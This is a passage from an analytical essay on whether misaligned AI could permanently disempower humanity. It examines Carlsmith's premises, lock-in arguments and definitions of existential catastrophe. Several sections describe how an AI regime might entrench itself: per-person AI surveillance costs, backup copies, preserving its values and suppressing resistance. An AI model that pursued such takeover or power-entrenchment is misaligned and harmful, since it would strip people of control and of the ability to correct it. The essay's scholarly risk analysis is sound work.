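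On this account, humanity differs from smaller groups in more than size, because it has no central authority and no explicit goals. Like Sienicki and Sienicki, Chin and colleagues think humanity could lose control through many delegations, each sensible, over a long time. They also cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to language models by late 2025, which makes it more likely that many AI systems will share flaws.

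Losses at the smaller scales don't necessarily add up to a loss for humanity. Everyone could get worse at fractions while humans remained in charge. One group can also gain control at another's expense, as when a government uses AI to restrict its citizens. A count of the people who lost power would include those citizens, but the human share of power would stay the same.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, defines loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control" when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Its scenarios vary in severity and in how widely their effects spread, up to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, but it does not specify how many people are affected at each level. Because the definition says "anyone", there would be no loss of control if 10,000 collaborators really controlled the AI systems,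 however powerless everyone else was.

That chapter also concentrates on systems that actively undermine human control, and leaves growing reliance on AI mostly to a separate discussion of human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control if there is no clear path to regaining control. It allows for the loss to involve one AI system or many, but gives no threshold for how much of humanity must be affected.

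Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to put numbers on the scale. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios involving loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They used that damage to stand for both severity, meaning how many people are affected and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. They then sorted events into three categories:

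- Deviation causes less than about $1.4 billion of damage and is easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. The lost continent scenario fits neither category well, because the loss is permanent but most of the world's governments survive.

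Stix and colleagues use a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, with $550 trillion at the top. By their formula, the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise scores about 81. The remaining 19 points cover everything worse, up to the end of humanity, and the fifth premise has no clear place among them. All four strict scenarios involve extinction. Carlsmith's 2021 report appears to be the source of one, although his premise doesn't require anyone to die. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method.

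Better data wouldn't solve the problem, since the comfortable population with no say would score close to zero on any scale of economic damage.

Other scales have similar gaps. The highest severity level in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* involves "harm at scale" with few options for containment, which could describe a disaster in one country or in all of them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* has a dimension called reach, but it concerns whether harm spreads beyond those directly involved in an activity. The paper classes the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as internalised, the narrower of the two options, though these weapons could kill very large numbers of people.

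## Permanent and temporary losses of control

Carlsmith doesn't say what "permanently" means in the fifth premise. The simplest reading is that people never get their power back, for whatever reason. Whether a loss is permanent then depends on all of later history, so a loss that ended after ten million years would be temporary. A loss that people could have reversed quite easily would still count as permanent if they never tried.

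A stricter reading counts a loss of control as permanent only if recovery is physically impossible. This is too strict, because even extinction would be temporary if AI systems had stored human DNA and could in principle bring people back. A takeover by misaligned systems would also count as temporary, since they could choose to hand power back at any time. Carlsmith raises a similar difficulty, which he leaves unsolved, in a footnote about Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which depends on the futures that remain open to humanity. Excellent futures would still be "open" to AI systems that had taken over, but only in the sense that jumping out of a window is open to Carlsmith, who could do it but won't.

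Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of disempowerment depends instead on whether people have any realistic way to regain their influence. Neither temporary delegation nor "a finite interruption of control" is enough. They point out that two societies could lose the same amount of power while only one of them had a way to recover it. But they don't say how good a chance of recovery has to be to count as realistic, or whose means count. If the AI systems in charge were going to give up control on their own in 200 years, people would get their power back without having had any means of taking it.

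*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) instead uses probability, calling a feature of the world stable if an imaginary observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours would judge it very likely to last for a very long time. Lock-in happens when some important feature of the long-term future goes from being very uncertain to having a much smaller range of likely outcomes. *What is lock in*, a comparison of definitions, includes a similar one from 2023.

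Ord defines lock-in as key aspects of the future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on who is able to make such changes. It is hard to decide whether an AI system counts as able to make a change if it could do so but its goals rule it out.

| Case | Never recovers | Recovery physically impossible | No realistic means | Recovery very unlikely |
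|---|---|---|---|---|
| People always have a fair chance of retaking power, but never succeed | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI systems plan from the start to return power after 300 years, and do | No | No | Unclear | No |
| AI systems have a secure hold on power, but a freak accident destroys them after 50,000 years | No | No | Yes, until the accident | Yes, until the accident |
| People die out, and the AI systems keep their DNA but have no interest in using it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

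The probability reading suits the fifth premise best. On this reading, a loss of power is permanent once a very well-informed observer would give people almost no chance of ever recovering it. Permanence therefore depends on the situation people are in rather than on what later happens to them. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a low estimate of the chance of recovery doesn't prove that a loss is irreversible, and they are right about estimates made by ordinary people with poor evidence. The warning doesn't apply to the imaginary observer's estimate, because that estimate determines whether a loss counts as permanent, but nobody has access to it.

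### A simple model of recovery

Suppose that nearly everyone has lost power. Let r(t) be the chance that people regain it in decade t, if they haven't done so already. The chance that they never regain it is the chance of failing in every decade:

P(no recovery) = (1 − r(1)) × (1 − r(2)) × (1 − r(3)) × …

The numbers below are only an illustration. In each row people start with a 10% chance of recovering in the first decade.

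| Chance of recovery in each decade | Still powerless after a century | After five centuries | After a million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | 0.5% | Practically 0% | 0% |
| Falls slowly: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 74% | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| Halves: 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A constant chance of recovery, however small, rules out a permanent loss, and a falling chance can rule it out too. As long as no single decade makes recovery certain, people have some chance of remaining powerless forever if and only if the recovery chances for each decade add up to a finite total. If the chance starts at 10% and halves each decade, the total is 20%, so the loss could be permanent. If the chance in decade t is 10% divided by t, the total grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so the loss can't be permanent.

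In that slow case, recovery is mathematically certain, so anyone who takes "never" literally has to call the loss temporary, even though there is a 30% chance that people are still waiting after a million years. Finnveden and colleagues reserve "permanent" for lock-in of values that lasts until the end of a civilisation, but they think lock-in that ends earlier is also worth discussing if it lasts for at least millions of years and greatly affects how valuable the future is. Applying the same standard to the fifth premise would lose nothing that matters to the argument.

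The model also assumes that people can keep trying indefinitely. If they have a steady 10% chance of recovering each decade, but also a 2% chance each decade that they die out or the AI systems make recovery impossible, they fail to recover in one case out of six. Finnveden and colleagues make the general point that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. So a long struggle needn't favour people just because they only have to win once, since the same may be true of the AI systems.

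The model leaves out relapses as well. People who regained power might lose it again ten years later if they still didn't know how to build safe AI. Carlsmith counts a response as successful only if it stops the problem from coming back, and that seems the right standard for recovery.

### Why the chance of recovery might fall

Carlsmith observes that contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to avoid removal. It also tends to lessen on its own, and about half of the caesium-137 from Chernobyl had decayed within thirty years. AI systems that want to keep power would work against recovery. They could look for the people most likely to organise resistance, learn from each failed attempt at resistance, and fix any weakness it exposed.

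This is a good reason to expect the chance of recovery to fall. However, people can deter an intelligent opponent, bargain with it, or persuade it that it has made a mistake, none of which is possible with caesium.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI-run institution could keep backup copies of everything it needed to rebuild itself in many places, so that only a worldwide event could destroy it. But a copy on a forgotten hard drive has no factories, soldiers or electricity, and people who had retaken all of these would be back in charge even if they never found the copy. Backup copies would mainly make it harder for people to keep control after regaining it.

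Carlsmith lists other advantages that AI systems might have in a war. They might not have a "return address" against which people could threaten retaliation, and biological weapons wouldn't affect them. He also mentions that people would have an advantage because the world's infrastructure is designed for human use. This advantage would probably shrink over time, since after fifty years of AI rule, many roads, factories and power stations might suit machines instead of people.

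Human skills might also disappear. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs that AI is about to take, and after a couple of generations, nobody alive might have run a power grid or commanded an army. People could relearn much of this from books, as they have relearned lost techniques before, so the loss would usually delay recovery rather than prevent it. It would matter most if an opportunity to regain control lasted only a few months.

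Institutions may be harder to replace than skills. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a society can still have equipment, expertise and knowledge but be unable to bring them together where they are needed. Bringing them together takes working communications, clear authority and procedures that people trust. Institutions that appear independent may also fail together if they rely on the same network or source of information. A human resistance that organised through AI-run telephone systems would have this problem.

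Recovering control needn't mean bringing back the governments of 2026. For rebuilding after a collapse, Sienicki and Sienicki require only enough capacity for a viable human future, and a similarly lenient standard makes sense for political power. A new assembly with real authority over AI systems would be enough, even if none of the countries from before the loss still existed.

### Could AI rule last for millions of years?

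Finnveden and colleagues give the most detailed argument that a regime could become almost impossible to remove. They assume AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They think an institution run by such AI could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They argue that this is feasible but say much less about how likely it is.

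Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals accurately. Computers can do this by keeping several copies of the information and correcting any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being corrupted between checks. The chance that most copies are wrong is then about 0.03% with three copies and less than one in a billion with eleven.

Keeping the institution's values stable is harder. An AI system has to keep learning, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, new experiences might change them. To prevent this, the institution could consult an unaltered copy of an early system before each important decision. It could also take a majority vote among many systems with slightly different experiences. In the extreme, it could forbid whole areas of philosophy in case they led to a change in values.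 Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that some combination of these measures would work, but they accept that they can't identify and exclude every source of drift.

For the loss of control to be permanent, the institution in control would also have to survive natural disasters. Ord estimates that these have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. The most dangerous ones, such as large asteroid impacts, would do damage mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing plants. AI systems could survive this on nuclear power, but the people they rule could starve.

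The institution could watch human opponents individually. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, assigning one AI guard to each of 8 billion people would cost around $700 trillion a year, about six times world output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the guards would cost about 6% of world output. Computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade in the past, so this might not take long. Finnveden and colleagues think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough, since the institution would mainly need to stop people from building powerful weapons, founding a rival power, or escaping into space to do either.

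History seems to count against all this, because no government has lasted anything like a million years. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted for 12. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the usual causes of instability might disappear:

- Other countries invade or set an example. Germany lost a war, and the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet officials lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign rivals.
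- Leaders grow old and die, and their successors want something different. AI systems don't age. This may matter less than it seems, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing.
- New technology changes which values succeed, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism to spread. This would stop once civilisation had invented every important technology.

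The historical record is also a poor guide because whenever a human empire fell, other humans took over, so humanity as a whole never had to regain control. If one group of AI systems overthrew another, people might be no better off, just as chimpanzees have not gained power when human empires fell.

The fifth premise is therefore easier to satisfy than the lock-in that Finnveden and colleagues describe. AI rulers could change their goals, fight civil wars and replace one another every century, and human disempowerment would still be permanent as long as power never returned to people. Wars between AI systems would give people opportunities to regain power, particularly if one side wanted human help, but people would still need to have something useful to offer.

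The premise is harder to satisfy in another way. The stable institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe depends on AI systems that reliably do what it wants. Misaligned systems would probably take over because nobody had worked out how to make AI reliable, and they might have the same trouble with the systems they built to guard their own power. Finnveden and colleagues say that failing to solve alignment could lead to permanent human disempowerment, but their detailed case for stability is about institutions that have solved it. An AI ruler would have to solve the problem too, or avoid building successors much more capable than itself.

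Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant institution wouldn't have to make itself permanently secure at once. It could first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to prepare for the next few hundred years. This is the best argument that the chance of recovery falls quickly, as in the bottom row of the model. Finnveden and colleagues also expect AI to speed up technology and politics so much that people might see great upheaval within a single year. If so, most of the chance of recovery could come in the first few months.

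Lock-in had already attracted criticism before they wrote. Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, chose it as one of his own argument's two weakest points. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he called his treatment of it hand-wavy and admitted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* goes a long way towards providing one. (It grew partly out of an unfinished report by Riedel.)

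Several objections remain, most of which Finnveden and colleagues raise. A single hack might damage a highly centralised regime worldwide. An alien civilisation might arrive with a larger army. The economist Robin Hanson has described a future in which space colonies vary and compete, so that selection, rather than anyone's original plan, shapes what they become. Institutions that took philosophy seriously might eventually reach similar conclusions, whatever values they started with. If those conclusions included giving people a say in decisions again, disempowerment would end without a struggle. AI systems that foresaw and disliked this outcome could stop doing philosophy, but they would have to stop before it changed their minds.

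The case that AI rule could last for a very long time is fairly strong, at least if one AI system or a closely united group dominates the rest. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that such a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, because if it were willing to give up economic growth and new technology, very little could disturb it. It is much less clear whether misaligned systems would become that dominant.

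### Takeovers that might end by themselves

People might also regain power because the AI systems no longer had any reason to keep it from them. In a footnote, Bales suggests that a system might leave people alone once it outgrew his Goldilocks zone, because it would have little use for their labour and they would pose little threat to it. He thinks this is more likely if the system's goals are narrow.

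As an AI system improves, it may have less to fear from people, but controlling them also takes less effort. The system may still prefer to watch people if doing so takes almost no effort. It would stop only if its reasons for controlling them weakened faster than the effort required declined. One reason might last for a very long time, since people who were left alone could build another AI system, which might be a serious rival.

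If the systems stopped giving people orders but kept running industry, research and the settlement of space, they would no longer dominate people, but humanity would still be disenfranchised. Bales adds that very capable systems might change the world drastically, and that once people were no longer useful, the systems would have one less reason to avoid harming them. They might also take the land and energy that people needed. Temporary domination could therefore sometimes end in extinction.

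A total loss of power would be truly temporary only if the systems involved had goals that led them to take over the world and later give up control. It is hard to think of many such goals. The most plausible example may be Bales's coalition of systems with narrow goals, which would have no further reason to keep control once every member had finished its task. Whether people could then take over again would depend on what the tasks had been.

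People could also end a takeover by force. If misaligned systems controlled every government for eight months before engineers found a way to shut them down, nearly all of humanity would have lost power only temporarily, so the fifth premise would be false. It would still be false if the takeover had killed a billion people. A better-informed observer might have known during the takeover that the systems had a fatal weakness, even though the people living under them had good reason to think the loss was permanent.

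### Thorstad's doubt

Thorstad reviewed the draft of Carlsmith's report at Open Philanthropy's request. The summary of objections accompanying *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes him as sceptical of permanent disempowerment. He gave the fifth premise a probability of 0.5%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%, and put the overall probability of catastrophe at 0.00002%. One commenter laughed at that figure. Another defended extreme probabilities in principle, since people have to divide their confidence among millions of possibilities, but still thought some of the reviewers' numbers were ridiculous.

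It is hard to tell how much of the 0.5% is due to doubts about permanence, because the premise also requires nearly everyone to lose power in the first place. Carlsmith must think that a total loss of power, permanent or not, is at least 40% likely. Someone who disagreed with Carlsmith only about permanence would have to expect people to recover in about 99 cases out of 100 to arrive at 0.5%. A steady 10% chance of recovery per decade would reach that rate in about 420 years, so the position isn't absurd, but it assumes that the AI systems never strengthen their hold.

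In a 2026 paper, Thorstad doubts that AI systems would be ruthless in pursuing their goals. If he is right, there is less reason to expect them to keep guarding their power for thousands of years. His argument does less to rule out losses of control that would be permanent even if the systems stopped guarding their power. If people had died out, or had forgotten how to govern themselves, it would make little difference whether the systems still cared about keeping power.

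### A forecast that outlasts its deadline

Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see the claims "falsified or confirmed". The earlier premises can be checked by then. People will know whether anyone has built APS systems, and they should be able to estimate whether misaligned ones have caused a trillion dollars of damage. They will also know that the fifth premise is false if human governments are plainly in charge.

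People living through a loss of power won't be able to confirm directly that it is permanent. Suppose that nearly everyone loses power in 2060, and well-informed people think it equally likely that recovery is impossible and that it has a 10% chance of happening each decade. If no recovery has happened by 2070, they should raise the probability that the loss is permanent from 50% to only 53%. After a century without recovery, it would be 74%, and it wouldn't pass 99% for about 440 years if they had no other evidence.

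Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point without numbers. A failure to regain control by some date doesn't show that regaining it is impossible, and anyone who measures such a failure should report only that control had not been regained by then. To claim that the loss is permanent, they would need to explain why no realistic way of regaining control will ever become available. Extinction would come closest to establishing permanence by 2070, although no one would be alive to check the forecast.

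The deadline also makes the premise ambiguous when a loss becomes permanent only gradually. In the model where the chance of recovery halves each decade, people who lose power in 2060 have a 19% chance of ever regaining it. If they still haven't regained it by around 2110, their remaining chance drops below 1%. Suppose they never recover. If "permanently" means that people never regain power, the premise came true in 2060. If it means that they have almost no chance left, the premise was still false in 2070 and came true around 2110.

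Forecasters could avoid much of this by asking separately whether nearly all of humanity will have lost power to misaligned systems by 2070 and how likely such a loss would be to last. People could in principle answer the first question in 2070. Carlsmith's 40% combines his answers to both, and he doesn't say how. He might think that such a loss is 50% likely and that people would have a one in five chance of recovering, or that it is 40% likely and they would never recover.

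## Why the argument needs permanence

The sixth premise is that the disempowerment described in the fifth would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives this 95%, his highest probability for any of the six premises, though he says he hasn't thought about it very much. That confidence is reasonable only because the fifth premise rules out recovery.

### Two definitions and a takeover that ends

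Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". This could happen if no humans were left, if civilisation collapsed beyond recovery, or if it survived in a terrible form with little or no value. People living under permanent AI rule would normally fall into the third category, which Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia.

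Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, includes permanence in its definition. In a 2013 paper, he defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that Ord's official wording doesn't mention permanence, but that he makes clear elsewhere that he means it.

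In the same paper, Bostrom classifies risks by scope and severity. A risk may affect one person, a region or group, the whole living population, many generations, or almost every generation to come. Its harm may be barely noticeable, endurable or crushing. A crushing harm kills people or permanently ruins their quality of life. Existential risks are those that are crushing for almost every generation to come.

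Suppose that misaligned AI systems take power from nearly everyone in 2060 and people take it back in 2160. About four generations grow up under AI rule. Even if that rule were the worst thing that had ever happened, it would fall one step short of existential on Bostrom's scale of scope. It also wouldn't be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, as long as the people of 2160 could still build a good future.

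The grid is less suited to the case of the comfortable population that has no say in civilisation's direction. Every future generation would be powerless, but the grid measures severity by quality of life, and theirs would be excellent. Bostrom's written definition can still include this case, because a pleasant life for everyone may be far less than civilisation could have achieved. That makes the written definition the better guide to the sixth premise.

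### How much a lost century costs the long-term future

In a passage in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, Bostrom estimates that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. At that rate, setting civilisation back by a century is no worse than adding a one-in-ten-million chance of existential catastrophe.

This assumes the century is merely empty, and a cruel takeover would be much worse. But suppose humanity would otherwise have a million equally good years ahead of it. Greaves suggests that an existential catastrophe might have to destroy 50% or 90% of the future's value. To destroy even 50%, the century of AI rule would have to be about 5,000 times as bad as an ordinary century is good.

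Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in this century and tortures them all. By 2200 the sadist and the victims are gone and life returns to normal. If there were enough victims, the loss could equal that of human extinction, so in principle harm can be that bad without being permanent. She calls the case unrealistic and suggests that a definition might require permanence to keep attention on the cases people worry about.

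If the fifth premise didn't include "permanently", temporary takeovers like the one that ends in 2160 could make it true, and the sixth premise would be false in those cases. Suppose that a total loss of power is 50% likely and that people would reverse one in five such losses. Carlsmith's 95% would then apply only to the four in five that were permanent, and if no reversed takeover were an existential catastrophe, the probability of the sixth premise would drop to 76%. The two premises together would still come to 38%, the same as with his own 40% and 95%. The argument therefore needs permanence, but the sixth premise could account for it instead of the fifth.

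### What "potential" means

Both definitions depend on humanity's potential, and Ord deliberately doesn't say exactly what that is. Carlsmith's footnote on the definition considers several possibilities.

On the simplest reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future still open to it. This reading makes the sixth premise false even if nearly everyone has lost power permanently, because excellent futures would stay open to AI rulers who would never choose them. Counting only the futures that people could bring about themselves doesn't help much. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still open, so humanity has kept all its potential, though it will probably never realize any of it. She adds that even extinction might not count as a loss of potential, since random quantum fluctuations could conceivably put humanity back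 together.

Ord also mentions defining humanity's potential as how well things would go, on average, if humanity followed the best possible policy. Greaves rejects this definition because it assumes away the failures people worry about. For example, a permanent human dictatorship is a catastrophe because the dictator won't follow the best policy.

The best-policy reading handles AI takeovers better, but only if "humanity" means the people who have lost power. Even their best efforts would achieve almost nothing, so their potential would be gone and the sixth premise would be true. But Ord uses the word more broadly. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* notes that he doesn't mean to exclude the value of successors to *Homo sapiens*, and that he says "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. If the AI rulers are moral agents,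 the best policy would include good behavior by them, and humanity would have kept its potential. The sixth premise would then depend on whether the systems that took over were moral agents, which seems like the wrong question.

The remaining option is expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their likelihood. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They wanted to handle a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escape. It would be strange to deny that entering the regime was an existential catastrophe, but also strange to call it one if humanity later escaped, since the loss wouldn't have been permanent. On their definition, entering the regime is a catastrophe because it removes most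 of the expected value. An escape is a separate piece of great good fortune, which they call an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

This suits the sixth premise much better. If AI rulers could create a wonderful future but almost certainly won't, that possibility adds very little to expected value. But the premise then depends on how good the future was expected to be before the takeover. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and a future under AI rule is worth 5. If the future under human control was worth 100 on average, the takeover destroys 95% of its value. If it was worth only 8, because people were likely to ruin it themselves, the takeover destroys 38%, which may not be enough to count. Someone very pessimistic about humanity therefore has less reason to accept the premise.

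Carlsmith also worries that expected value depends on what people believe. If someone's current beliefs determine the probabilities, then learning that the universe is much smaller than expected could count as an existential catastrophe, even though the only change is in what people know.

The same problem affects takeovers. Suppose people under AI rule think there is a 10% chance that it is unbreakable. Their future is worth 100 if they recover and nothing if they don't, so its expected value is 90. Then they find proof that the rule is unbreakable, and the expected value drops to zero. The discovery looks like the catastrophe, even though the takeover did the damage. The takeover might never have looked catastrophic, because people expected to reverse it.

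Greaves, who discusses a similar case involving a secretly unbreakable dictatorship, proposes considering only what an event causes, not what it reveals. Finding the proof doesn't make the rule unbreakable. The method, which philosophers call counterfactual imaging, takes each way the world might be, adds the discovery, and changes only what the discovery affects. The rule is still breakable in 90% of these cases (in which the proof must be mistaken), and the expected value is still 90. The method also works for the small universe, since learning the size of the universe doesn't make it smaller.

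Another solution is to use objective chances, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord intended. Greaves gives the example of President Kennedy, who put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even, and was describing how dangerous the situation really was. She slightly prefers counterfactual imaging, because it is hard to say which science objective chances should come from. But objective chances fit the fifth premise well if permanence depends on what a very well-informed observer would expect.

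The table applies these readings to the takeover that ends in 2160, assuming that the century itself destroys only a small part of the future's value. Greaves considers another option, which is to measure the value actually lost.

| Reading | Recovery was likely all along | Recovery was a 1% stroke of luck |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent destruction of potential, in Bostrom's words | Not a catastrophe | Unclear |
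| Best future still open | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| Value actually lost | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| Expected value lost | Not a catastrophe | A catastrophe in 2060, then a eucatastrophe |

On the expected-value reading, the fifth premise requires more permanence than the sixth does. If people had a 20% chance of regaining power, few would call their disempowerment permanent. But if AI rule had no value, the takeover would still have destroyed about 80% of the future's expected value.

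### Could permanent disempowerment turn out well?

Two of the report's reviewers doubted the sixth premise for reasons unrelated to recovery. According to the summary in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Aschenbrenner thinks that AI systems people failed to correct would probably have values that are only subtly wrong, and might even be better than human values. The philosopher Christian Tarsney finds it plausible that when AI systems disempower people, people should have given those systems power but didn't.

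Greaves writes that if intelligent, sentient AI replaced humans as the dominant kind of being on Earth, this needn't be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She adds that even unconscious AI might create huge numbers of other beings whose lives went well.

Thorstad lists further grounds for denying the premise. Perhaps adding happy people who would otherwise never have existed doesn't make the world better, or perhaps our descendants would mostly suffer. These are reasons to doubt that a future without humans would be catastrophic. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that AI rule over surviving humans would be, because those people exist and can be wronged. As Greaves notes, people who don't regard extinction as terrible are still likely to see a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

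To illustrate his doubt that intelligence leads to good values, Carlsmith describes a version of chess in which the aim is to lose. A program built to play it will get better at losing as it gets more intelligent, but it won't start to see that it ought to win or reduce poverty instead. He accepts that this shows only that high intelligence *can* go with bad goals, a combination that might still be rare in practice.

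In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) discuss Müller and Cannon's view that the combination would be unlikely in the systems that matter. Müller and Cannon argue that an AI system would need the kind of general intelligence that includes reflecting on its own goals to threaten humanity, and that a system that reflected would seek ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that plenty of people have threatened large parts of humanity without coming to seek it. Reflection can also fail to change behaviour. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that an all-powerful dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out to keep the same preferences.

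People also can't safely rely on AI systems having practical reasons to cooperate. Carlsmith notes that these reasons depend on how much power each side has, and by the time the sixth premise applies, people have almost none.

Aschenbrenner's view could hold even if intelligence doesn't produce good values, since the systems could have picked up roughly decent ones in training. Whether roughly decent is good enough depends partly on how much better the best use of resources is than the likely alternatives, a question *Beyond Existential Risk* raises. If the best use is more than a thousand times better, even slightly mistaken values could waste nearly all the value those resources could produce. The evidence is thin and mixed, and the paper remains agnostic. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense,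 which suggests that the best experiences might be far better than ordinary ones. But in the paper's straw polls, people generally wouldn't risk a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences.

Even if the best use of resources were far better than the others, that wouldn't clearly support the sixth premise, because people might miss the best use too. Suppose that humans would achieve 30% of the best possible value and the AI systems 20%. Disempowerment would then destroy a third of the value humans would have achieved, which is a terrible loss but perhaps not an existential catastrophe. If the systems would achieve only 1%, the loss is 97%. The sixth premise depends on people being much more likely than their AI rulers to find out what is valuable and act on it.

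Carlsmith thinks sophisticated AI systems might be moral patients, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, and that they might one day be justly entitled to political rights and autonomy. He also thinks people have very little idea how to tell which systems qualify. But he again answers a worry like Tarsney's by saying that people should share power only by choice.

That is a good reason to oppose forcing it on people, but it doesn't show that the result would lack value. If AI systems seized power and then governed better than people ever would have, they might have wronged everyone alive without destroying humanity's long-term potential. And if humans were wrong to refuse to share power, permanent human control could be the worse future, with vast numbers of digital beings denied any rights.

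The reply works better as a point about probability. Systems that take power from nearly everyone against their designers' intentions are probably not typical of AI that deserves power. This is a reason to think the sixth premise is likely. But 5% seems low for the chance that the misalignment is subtle, that the AI systems have justified claims, or that they have good values by luck, given that Carlsmith calls some of the relevant questions complicated.

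### Could a temporary loss be a catastrophe?

People can regain their power and still be able to achieve little with it. Suppose a takeover lasts only eight months but includes a war with nuclear and biological weapons. The survivors govern themselves afterwards, but they live by subsistence farming and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. Greaves includes a collapse like this, caused by nuclear war or a pandemic, among the existential catastrophes that don't involve extinction. The fifth premise would still be false, because nobody has power over the survivors. The conclusion requires a lasting loss of potential, and a lasting loss of power is only one way to cause it.

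A temporary takeover might also do permanent but less than total damage. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that decisions in the coming century about world government, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of other star systems could become effectively irreversible. AI rulers might make all of these decisions during a hundred years in power, and their human successors might be unable to undo them.

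The paper separates an action's effect on the chance of existential catastrophe from its effect on how good the future is otherwise. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript b stands for doing nothing in particular and x for taking the action:

Total effect = (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>) × K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub> × (K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

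In the paper's example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5% worse at all future times. If the future is otherwise worth 1, preventing extinction adds 0.01 and authoritarian control subtracts 0.05, a net change of −0.04, yet anyone who considered only existential risk would still choose the government.

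By the same arithmetic, a temporary AI takeover that left every later period 5% worse off would do as much expected harm as a 5% chance of losing the whole future. Yet it would not meet the threshold in the fifth premise or the usual definitions of existential catastrophe.

Bostrom has acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with few in between. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to doubt that they are. Different groups might divide up the resources of space, for example, and use some of them well and others badly. A world in which people permanently shared power with misaligned AI could also fall in between. If people kept half of everything, the fifth premise would be false, even though perhaps half of the future's value would be lost.

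### The people who are alive now

The threshold can also seem to be about the wrong people. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers think about existential risk, describes Bostrom's definitions as techno-utopian. In the approach it criticises, failing to realise an enormous potential value counts as an existential catastrophe, which people have an overwhelming moral obligation to prevent. The paper describes definitions based on expected value as very similar, so switching to one of those wouldn't answer the objection.

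The objection is serious. If AI systems ruled from 2060 to 2160, almost everyone alive at the start would die under AI rule, and so would most of their children. For them, the takeover might as well be permanent. Even if it also killed a billion people, the fifth premise would be false, just as it would be if AI had never caused any trouble. Yet a 1% chance of such a takeover means 10 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to try to prevent it without considering anyone born later.

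The natural reply is that the threshold sorts outcomes by type without ranking every harm, just as a doctor who calls diabetes chronic and a heart attack acute isn't saying which is worse. Carlsmith uses the definition to pick out events that should greatly concern people who care about the long-term future, and he invites readers to substitute their own definition. His fourth premise covers damage of more than a trillion dollars, so he doesn't ignore smaller disasters.

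This is a fair defence of his argument, but a weaker defence of how some people use the concept. When Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians, he was ranking harms, and that ranking can matter a great deal in practice. Suppose a government can fund either secure archives and reserve institutions that would help people regain power after a takeover, or better safeguards against any takeover. Both could make permanent disempowerment equally unlikely, but only the safeguards would do much for the people who would otherwise spend the rest of their lives without power.

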